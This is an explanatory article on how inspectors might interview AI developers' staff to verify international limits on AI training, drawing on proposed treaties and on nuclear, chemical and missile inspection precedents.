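# Interview protocols for verifying agreements on AI development

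## What an AI agreement would need checked, and what interviews could add

An interview protocol for an AI agreement is a set of rules for how inspectors question the people who build AI systems, to find out whether a state and its companies are keeping to limits they have accepted. The rules cover whom inspectors may question, where, about what and with whom present, and how they record and use the answers. The interviews are part of verification, in which one party (the verifier) checks whether another (the prover) is keeping to an agreement. Here the prover is a state together with its AI developers. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites already question staff, and writers who propose the same for AI rely on that precedent.

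No AI agreement that includes verification interviews is in force, and nobody has published a full protocol for them, but political interest has grown quickly. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026); the software developer Simon Willison later gave the count as 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary arguing that only political will is missing. Political will was still missing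 in September, when Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers make it using computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power comes from thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, with Nvidia's H100 a common standard for comparison. The model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the chips repeatedly pass data through the function, and the software alters the parameters slightly each time to improve the output.

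The first large run, pre-training, uses enormous datasets to give the model general abilities. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples, or they use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to a high score. They also evaluate the model, for instance by testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, and each measurement is called a capability result. Everyday use of a finished model, which engineers call inference, mostly runs on chips that could also do training. Counting chips therefore cannot show whether an operator's chips only do inference, and MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concludes that other states need some way to test an operator's claim that they do.

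### What an agreement might limit

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to quantify, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains a draft treaty that shows how a FLOP limit could work. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and MIRI thinks that building it under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring for anything over 10^22. These limits are severe enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, which took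 about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s where they like, but require anything bigger to be in a declared facility. This limit follows from the same numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and roughly double that in 8-bit. If half of the 8-bit capacity does useful work, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 × 10^12, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations a second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes two years.

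A cap on training runs becomes less effective over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips.

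An agreement could also forbid developers from releasing a model before testing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how much a new model eases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely.

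### Declared and undeclared activity

Checking starts from declarations, which are formal statements by the prover about its chips, training runs, data or test results. Under the draft treaty, each state would hand over a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, listing their locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Each state would also report every training run above the monitoring threshold before the run began, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP.

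Baker and colleagues separate testing what the prover declared from finding what it left out. For declared computing, the verifier must establish that the developers produced their models and outputs as they claim, and that the test results are genuine. For undeclared computing, the verifier must establish that known data centres have no unexplained capacity, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

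The search for unexplained capacity is called compute accounting. In a hypothetical case, a data centre could have performed 10 × 10^24 FLOP over three months, and inspectors have confirmed declared jobs totalling 9.5 × 10^24. The remaining 5 × 10^23 is too little for a forbidden run of 10^24, but it is five times the draft treaty's limit on post-training, so the inspectors would still have to account for it.

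An inspector can compare interview answers with a declaration. For example, a dozen people should know whether a training run began on 3 March on particular chips, as declared. A hidden project has no declaration to check, so the inspector depends on someone letting something slip or wanting to talk.

Research is even harder to verify, because it needs so little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Proving that an idea works at scale takes far more computing power and is easier to detect. But power meters and satellites are of little help with the early work. Most of the evidence for it is in researchers' memories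 and notes, which is probably the best single argument for interviewing them.

### What the proposals have said about interviews

The literature often recommends interviews but barely describes them. One of the more concrete lists of topics is in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could detect AI-related threats to national security. It proposes regular official interviews with employees of frontier companies about the most impressive capabilities, the extent to which AI is speeding up research, the capabilities most worrying for national security, and the company's safety plans and culture. These are sensible questions for a government that wants early warning from domestic companies. If a rival state's inspectors asked about the most impressive capabilities, however, the question would look much like espionage, and the answer would not show whether anyone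 had broken a rule.

A month later, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) extended the use of interviews to international agreements in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They describe ten verification methods, three of which need the inspected state to grant access. One of these three is the on-site inspection of AI developers, in which inspectors would review code, check safeguards and interview key staff. The interviews would be semi-structured, with set topics and room to follow up, and staff could use them to raise security concerns. The paper covers interviews in only part of one sentence, and the detail is in a companion paper. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could conceal code from the inspectors, or finish the work inside an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Interviews at registered developers would not reach the staff of that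 organisation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long MIRI catalogue, lists interviews as a separate mechanism. States would let international inspectors interview AI development staff about compliance, in neutral places and with guarantees of safety. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility "High" and put the time needed at under a year. They also call whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and flexible enough to test loosely worded safety commitments that technical tools cannot measure.

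That rating measures how readily states could start, not how much they would learn. In the same catalogue, Scher and Thiergart give the same rating, high and under a year, to developers' self-reported evaluations, which they say provide very little confidence on their own. Readiness still matters, because many of the technical alternatives would have to be built first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a scheme that needs special hardware in data centres and a further data centre that both sides have verified. If states wanted an agreement next spring, they would have people to interview but very little of the hardware. Even so, MIRI reduced interviews to a one-line footnote when it summarised the catalogue for general readers in 2026.

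#### Interviews as one of six layers

Baker and colleagues give interviews more prominence than any earlier work. They set out six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people.

| Layer | What the verifier would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of activity that the chips themselves record | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
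| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Technical, logistical and security obstacles; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, set against declared jobs | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
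| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial; third parties can hardly confirm it |

Baker and colleagues think interviews could help with every one of the checking tasks, declared and undeclared, mainly by exposing inconsistencies. They mention better lie detection as a possible aid and warn that states could abuse it. (The polygraph is no answer at present. The CIA and the NSA require it of all personnel, but as Scher notes, scientists have not established that it is a reliable screening tool.)

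The case for the interview layer is that a big violation needs many people. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and the staff of such a project, if it were secret, would all have to tell the same false story. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 2 per cent chance of letting something slip under questioning. The chance of at least one slip is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, with ten accomplices, and about 87 per cent with a hundred.

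Those figures are invented, and assuming independence overstates how well the inspectors would do. A determined state would rehearse its people together and keep most of them ignorant. Inspectors could not catch a technician in a lie if she honestly believes that she maintains an ordinary cluster.

Baker and colleagues call the framework's layers largely independent and hold that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. For interviews, this is hard to reconcile with their own judgment of "unclear effectiveness". The layers that rely on people also don't look very independent of each other. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, but does not affect the readings of a power meter. It is safer to conclude that interviews add most when inspectors combine them with the technical layers, and that three kinds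 of human testimony should not count as three separate proofs.

#### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers the verification of research limits, and the first possible mechanism it lists is interviews with researchers. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, and a research division of the treaty's technical body would coordinate them. They would interview people who once worked on restricted research and people whose current work is close to it. A researcher's home state may oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. The article also provides for tracking where such researchers work and for placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Reports on the findings would go to the treaty's Executive Council, with as much sensitive material as possible withheld.

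Article IX lists mechanisms that the division "could" adopt, and the parties must assist in carrying them out. But it doesn't require researchers to attend interviews or answer truthfully, and it sets no rules on place, topics or records. Article X, on challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site), would give inspectors access within 24 hours and let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving the site, but it gives no right to question anyone there. The Executive Council must also approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

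In their commentary, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Ten inspection teams, each holding two interviews a day, could see all 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. The main chip companies employ about a million people, and the commentary suggests monitoring those companies instead of interviewing their staff. It also mentions interviewing technicians who know how to build data centres as one way for a state to find chips within its own borders.

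In June 2026 Aaron Scher returned to the subject alone, describing 28 mechanisms for verifying research limits and giving interviews one paragraph. Inspectors would ask high-risk researchers whether they had done restricted research since the ban. Scher thinks states could introduce interviews without much difficulty. But he puts them fourth out of eight for detecting covert projects, after whistleblowers and two forms of intelligence gathering, and leaves them off his list for declared organisations. Wasil and colleagues had instead made interviews part of inspections of known developers. That seems the better use of them, because an inspector can check answers against a known developer's records. Scher may assume that the full-time auditors on his list would talk to the staff around them. AI Frontiers, which proposes placing inspectors throughout the laboratories, states in one sentence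 that they would talk to staff.

Scher also raises the problem of automated research, which earlier proposals could largely ignore. AI companies are working toward this, and AI systems may do a substantial share of their research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Interviews can only draw on what people know. If a few managers direct a great many AI agents, there are fewer possible witnesses, and so less chance that one of them lets something slip.

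### How an interview differs from whistleblowing

Most of these proposals mention interviews and whistleblowing together, but the two work differently. A whistleblower believes that someone is breaking the rules, chooses when and how to report it, and accepts the risk. In an interview, the inspector takes the initiative. The interviewee may have nothing to reveal, may be determined to hide what they know, or may know a revealing fact without realizing its significance.

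Suppose a technician moved four hundred chips to another building in May because her manager asked her to, and the state neither gave the 14 days' notice nor waited for the approval that the draft treaty requires. She wouldn't call a hotline because she doesn't know of any violation, but she would probably tell an inspector who asked what she did in May, and her answer would expose the breach. Interviews can also catch a loyal participant who lies badly, though neither interviews nor hotlines do much to detect one who lies well.

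Whistleblowing and interviews also need different legal provisions. A whistleblower needs a safe channel, protection from retaliation and perhaps a place of refuge. Article X of the draft treaty offers generous protections, which extend to relatives and close associates, include asylum, and void any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent whistleblowing. Interviews require inspectors to have a right to ask questions and employees to have a reason to answer, but Article IX provides neither.

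Interviews can still help a whistleblower. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state might physically or digitally prevent its employees from contacting the verifier, and they suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker. An employee with something to report would then not have to find the inspectors, and if everyone on a list is interviewed, attending would not identify her as a whistleblower. But the draft treaty would permit an official of her own government to sit in, and she could hardly report that government in front of the official.

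## Nuclear and chemical inspections as models

The precedents for interviewing AI developers come from three kinds of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites. The United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) have inspected each other's missiles. Inspectors ask questions in all three, but their rights to do so differ considerably, and only the chemical weapons treaty spells out a right to interview the staff of an inspected site.

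| Agreement | Whom inspectors may ask | Who is present | Refusal | What they can compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards agreement | The state, about its reports | State representatives, if the state wishes | The state must clarify its reports; no rule covers interviews | Accounts, operating records, the inspectors' own measurements |
| Additional Protocol | The state, about its wider declarations | State representatives, if the state wishes | As above | What inspectors see on site, environmental samples, some records |
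| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any of the facility's personnel | State representatives | The state may object to a question as irrelevant; inspectors may report a refusal | Documents, and items the inspectors choose to examine |
| US-Russian missile treaties | The escort | The escort | The escort is expected to clarify | Declared numbers, types and dimensions |

### What nuclear inspectors may ask

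The IAEA has formally had a broad right to question people from the start. Article XII of its Statute, as printed in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with" safeguarded materials, equipment or facilities. An inspector could therefore question a plant operator, an accountant or a purchasing clerk.

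In practice, the IAEA works under separate, narrower agreements with each state. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows inspectors to examine records, measure nuclear material, check instruments, apply seals and cameras, and use "other objective methods" of proven technical feasibility. The list does not mention interviews, which are hard to classify as an objective method.

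Inspectors do talk to operators. The model agreement forbids them to run a plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any operation they need to see. But when they want a report explained, the state must provide the explanation, and IAEA guidance allows 30 days for the reply, which gives officials ample time to agree on an answer. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, with access to further information or places, though it has rarely carried one out.

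The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened access to places far more than access to people. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. States that accept the protocol declare much more and admit inspectors to many more locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting. Article 6 lists what inspectors may do there, such as look around, take environmental samples and measure radiation, but does not mention interviews. The state must make every reasonable effort to tell the IAEA, on request, who is working at a location that seems connected to a nuclear site, but this does not give inspectors a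 right to question those people.

Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, likewise writes in *IAEA Safeguards* that neither text elaborates a right of access to persons. He nevertheless thinks the right exists. The NPT requires safeguards agreements to accord with the Statute, so in his view no agreement can override Article XII. But he reports that the IAEA's staff felt unable to act on that argument. In 2005, when Iran was restricting whom inspectors could interview, the IAEA asked for access to individuals as a measure that went beyond the formal requirements of both texts, which suggests that its officials did not believe they already had the right.

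Goldschmidt proposed a temporary protocol that would apply only to a state the IAEA had found in breach of its obligations. The UN Security Council would make it binding. Inspectors could reach individuals within 24 hours, at their usual workplace or another relevant place, record the interviews, and bring their own experts and interpreters. He designed these terms to prevent interviews he considered nearly worthless, held months late in an office run by the host government, with several officials watching and a state camera probably running.

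### What chemical inspectors may ask

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers interviews in one paragraph of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Inspectors may interview any of a facility's personnel, in the presence of the inspected state's representatives, "with the purpose of establishing relevant facts". They may request only the information they need for the inspection, and the state must supply it.

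The paragraph also allows a state representative to object to a question they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team maintains that it is relevant, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. The team may note in its report any refusal to permit an interview or allow an answer, along with any explanation the state gave.

Suppose an inspector asks a shift supervisor why her crew cleaned a reactor vessel twice in April. The state's representative objects, the head of the inspection team insists, and the question goes to a ministry in writing. The inspectors will then get the government's prepared answer instead of the supervisor's unprepared one, though they will also have a record that the government did not want her to reply. An AI agreement that copied this clause would let a state replace a witness in the same way, just when her evidence began to matter.

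When inspectors arrive, facility representatives must brief them for up to three hours on the site and its work, which gives the team an official account to compare with what staff tell them later. The state must also provide or arrange interpretation for interviews where necessary, so the interpreter may be someone the state picked.

Inspectors have a wider right to interview people when they are investigating an alleged chemical attack. Part XI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the South African legal site Acts Online reproduces, lets them interview eyewitnesses, medical staff and people who may have been affected. An AI agreement could similarly give inspectors a limited right to question employees on routine visits and a broader one after a suspected breach.

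### What missile inspectors may ask

Missile inspectors work for the rival government, and each side has reason to treat them as possible spies. The inspected state therefore appoints an "in-country escort", a group of officials who stay with the inspectors throughout the visit and decide how they travel. The US State Department's *Cable 09STATE91106* (2009) contains a US negotiating draft for New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under the draft, inspectors have a right to request clarification of an ambiguity, but they must do so promptly and through the escort, who is to provide clarifications that may help to resolve it. Inspectors must go through the escort even if the technician who maintains the missile is standing beside it.

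This hindered the inspectors less than one might expect, because they had few questions that only a technician could answer. Under START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, they could look at a missile outside its container and measure it at points the escort designated, which could reveal whether the escort had misstated its type. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under an earlier treaty, watching every truck that left. They could rely on inspection at the gate to determine whether a truck was carrying a banned missile.

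### Testing a statement against a measured quantity

The nuclear system can also manage with weak rights to question people, because its core is an account that inspectors can test by measurement. Engineers call this nuclear material accountancy. A state divides its facilities into areas and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. At intervals the operator measures what is actually there, and the IAEA makes independent measurements. The "material unaccounted for" is the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

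material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

In a made-up example, a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 850. Its books show 250 kilograms, but the measured stock is 247, which leaves 3 kilograms unaccounted for. Whether that is alarming depends on the precision of the measurements. If the standard error of the whole balance is 2 kilograms, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about one time in fifteen. If it is half a kilogram, measurement error is not a believable explanation. The model agreement therefore requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

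One purpose of a routine inspection is to verify information on the possible causes of unaccounted material. If inspectors ask about a discrepancy and the operator says that 2 kilograms are stuck in the pipework, the inspectors can ask to have the pipes measured. They can also read the operating records, which must describe what the operator did to find the cause of any accidental loss. They can use his answer to decide where to measure next, so they do not have to judge whether he seems honest.

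Inspectors can also compare the sender's and receiver's measurements of the same shipment. To hide a false figure at one end, someone would have to report a matching false figure at the other.

Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that detailed statements are useful even when they are false, because they are easier to disprove. If Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, one visit may be enough to disprove its report, whereas an inspector would need to know about many bases to disprove a national total. His example of an accidental contradiction comes from the IAEA's investigation of a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Syria said that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy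 agency had stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

Part of this method carries over to AI chips. Inspectors can take last year's stock, add deliveries, subtract chips that the owner sold or scrapped, and compare the result with a count of the chips in the racks. Computation is harder to account for because nobody can store or weigh it afterwards. Chips in a data centre in December look the same whether they spent March on a forbidden training run or sat idle. Inspectors therefore have to rely on records made while the chips were running, and they need to establish who kept those records and who could have changed them.

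### How writers on AI have used the precedents

Baker's paper is the fullest attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. He reviewed three groups of agreements: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failures and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. Older and weaker systems did fail. Safeguards that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This is encouraging evidence for strong verification, although it can't account for violations that nobody has discovered.

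The Additional Protocol does not give the IAEA "wide authority to interview" people in a state's nuclear programme, as Baker claims it does. Goldschmidt, who had run the inspections, complained that it gave no such authority. Baker is right that the protocol allows inspections at nearly any location, but at a place the state has not declared, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. They may look around and use detectors there only if the samples fail to settle the question.

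The nuclear record suggests that officials will be reluctant to rely on a right to interview if they have to infer it from a general right to inspect. Someone drafting an AI agreement from Baker's description might assume that the general right is enough. MIRI's draft article on challenge inspections includes no right to interview.

The semi-structured interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed would need more than the nuclear agreements provide. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, but under it a representative could object to each follow-up question as irrelevant and have the state answer it in writing. The interviews would work better if the parties agreed in advance on which topics are relevant, so that disputes over individual questions were rare.

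In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and rates how feasible it would be. She discusses three at length, none of which is an interview. She rates a public database of news, research papers and leaks about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by developers as medium, and that of a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low. The inventory is modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA.

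The low rating has little bearing on a world that already has an AI agreement. Krawec gives it because a hardware inventory needs a central body with the power to demand one, and an agreement with inspections would presumably create such a body. In that case the inventory would probably be the most useful of the three for interviewers. A technician's account of which machines she installed is easier to check against a list of chips, servers and networking equipment than against press reports. The database would still help inspectors decide what to ask, for example if a company's job advertisements described a data centre the company had not declared.

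### Who inspects whom

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint in which about 60 people used its database of arms control agreements to draw lessons for AI. The resulting studies are short and exploratory, but they provide a quantitative comparison of inspectors from a rival state and inspectors from an international body.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms.) In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In agreements among three or more states, they do so under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent and an existing outside body under 21 per cent. International bodies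 carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms.

The two teams make different recommendations from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing laboratories, which they call bilateral oversight, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. But the bilateral mechanisms in the database are between states, so the 95 per cent figure is not evidence of how well a government inspects companies on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate for a multilateral treaty, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral secretariat's findings would be harder to dismiss as political. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and visit sites to investigate anomalies. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger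 a challenge inspection automatically, since states tend not to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores how demanding each treaty's verification is from 0 to 100, based on six features, including the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the others, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the top scores better than the weapons' danger does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict terms of each other. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be harder to obtain.

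None of the six features measures whether inspectors may question staff, and a high score does not indicate that they may. New START ranks second, yet the American draft for it had inspectors put their questions through an escort. The chemical convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview employees, and its inspectors are international civil servants. Two treaties are too few to establish a rule, but the obvious explanation for the difference is that a state risks less by letting a neutral official question its engineers than by letting a rival's official do so.

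That is awkward for MIRI's draft treaty, under which Americans and Chinese would interview each other's researchers. The treaty combines the most intrusive kind of questioning with the inspectors the host state has most reason to distrust. International staff could ask the questions instead, on topics agreed between the two governments. But they would need enough expertise to understand the answers, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

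### Where the analogy holds

The comparison with nuclear inspections works best for hardware. Making weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step towards a bomb, and both materials are rare, so the IAEA can focus on tracking them. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and operators gather them by the thousand in large data centers that use a lot of power. States can declare these chips and data centers for inspectors to count. Serial numbers, which missile inspectors used to detect substitutions, would serve the same purpose for chips.

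Baker also argues that states should find it politically tolerable to disclose the locations of their data centres, because they have disclosed more sensitive sites before. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their civil nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. He limits these claims to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and he assumes that engineers will first develop secure and affordable ways to check the chips without exposing their users' data.

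### Where it breaks down, and what its defenders reply

Nuclear accountancy depends on material being in only one place at a time. If someone removes five kilograms of plutonium from a store, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains, but if an engineer copies a model's parameters to another data centre, the original file is unchanged and inspectors will find nothing missing. Developers can also alter a model after an inspection by training it further. Uranium can be enriched further too, but that requires centrifuges, which inspectors can look for.

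Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to police because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. The contrast is less sharp with nuclear technology. Baker explains that an operator can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they produce weapon-usable uranium. Inspectors have dealt with that problem for decades by measuring the uranium, but no comparable measurement exists for a model's purpose.

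A further difficulty is that AI training leaves no lasting physical residue. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find tiny particles of material that a state says was never there. A training run produces heat that soon disperses and files that somebody can delete. This objection is weaker than critics tend to allow, because nuclear inspectors have the same problem with some kinds of work. Goldschmidt points out that much research on turning nuclear material into a weapon can happen without any nuclear material, so wiping surfaces may find nothing. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare some nuclear fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material. For states already in breach, Goldschmidt wanted inspectors to have access to the people who had done weapons research of this kind. The argument for interviewing AI researchers about small-scale experiments is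 similar, but Goldschmidt's idea remained a proposal and so has no record of success.

Private companies hold many of the secrets in AI. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also visit commercial plants, and the Additional Protocol provides for managed access to protect proprietary information. But secrets are harder to separate from evidence in AI. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a bomb, but if an inspector asks an AI researcher why a training run needed only half the expected computing power, a truthful answer may reveal the company's most valuable discovery. Baker proposes developing chip-based checks that confirm compliance without revealing code or data. These could work for hardware, but they do little for interviews, because a researcher cannot explain a method without revealing it.

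Baker also answers the complaint that AI lacks the necessary institutions by noting that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He would therefore start with a limited system that states could expand quickly once they had the political will. The nuclear systems took decades to develop, and the pace of AI leaves less time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical convention's inspection rules have stayed largely the same since 1997.

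Krawec argues that critics reject an "IAEA for AI" as an organisation without asking which of the IAEA's tools would work. This is a fair reply to several of the objections. Nobody can keep a material balance for software, but that does not rule out keeping one for chips, and the chemical convention's interview clause could apply to an AI laboratory with few changes because nothing in it depends on chemistry. But Krawec also attributes the IAEA's success to how its analysts compare a state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside information. Inspectors who had only an interview clause would have no means of checking the answers they were given. For research done on only a handful of chips, they may have nothing to compare those answers with except what other researchers say.

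## Who is interviewed, where, and who else is present

Inspectors can learn only what their interviewees know. A technician who installs chips in a hidden data centre and a researcher who falsifies a test result may know nothing about each other's work. Inspectors should therefore start from a possible violation, work out who would have to take part in it or would notice it, and then find those people.

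### Matching people to violations

Baker and colleagues listed the employees who would have information about three types of violation. They made the list for whistleblower programmes, but it works just as well for interviews.

| Violation | Employees who would know about it |
|---|---|
| False declarations about declared AI work | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials who ordered or coordinated the violation; engineers who deceive the monitoring equipment |
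| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work, or on permitted work altered to conceal it; officials; engineers who deceive the monitoring equipment; staff who manage or oversee the cluster |
| Undeclared large-scale computing | Researchers and engineers, officials and deceivers of equipment, as above; staff who design, build, maintain and guard the data centre; suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

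The officials include senior executives, advisers and lower-level managers, in government as well as in companies that collude with it.

More kinds of people know about a violation if it involves construction. A few members of one team could falsify a test result, but a secret data centre needs builders, guards, a power supply and someone to pay the bills. An electrician may know only that she connected a large building to the grid, but if she gives inspectors the address, they can check whether the site was declared.

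Some violations also require rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware all know each other. Another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors could plausibly meet most of the leading researchers and ask whether anyone had approached them about defeating a monitoring device. Secretly changing the design of an existing chip would also be difficult because, according to an interviewee with manufacturing experience, the normal process requires several people to sign off and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors would therefore know whom to ask.

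Baker and colleagues counted the developers' own staff credited in company papers on well-known models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, including 712 core contributors. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies defined "contributor" differently. The lists also leave out most of the people in the bottom row of the table, and OpenAI's leaves out the Microsoft staff who supported the training infrastructure. Scher considers tens of thousands of relevant researchers a reasonable estimate for the whole field in 2026. His range runs from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company.

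Published credits are useful to inspectors because they contain names that the state did not select for the inspection, but a secret project would not publish credits.

### Checking that the right people have come

The inspected state or company will usually supply the list of staff, perhaps from a register that the agreement requires. It could omit people or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for each person in publications and on social media, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and check whether the number of people presented is normal for the work. If a company presents four people as the entire operations team of a cluster with 50,000 chips, inspectors could ask who works at night. Baker and colleagues add that members of a false or incomplete group could expose the deception.

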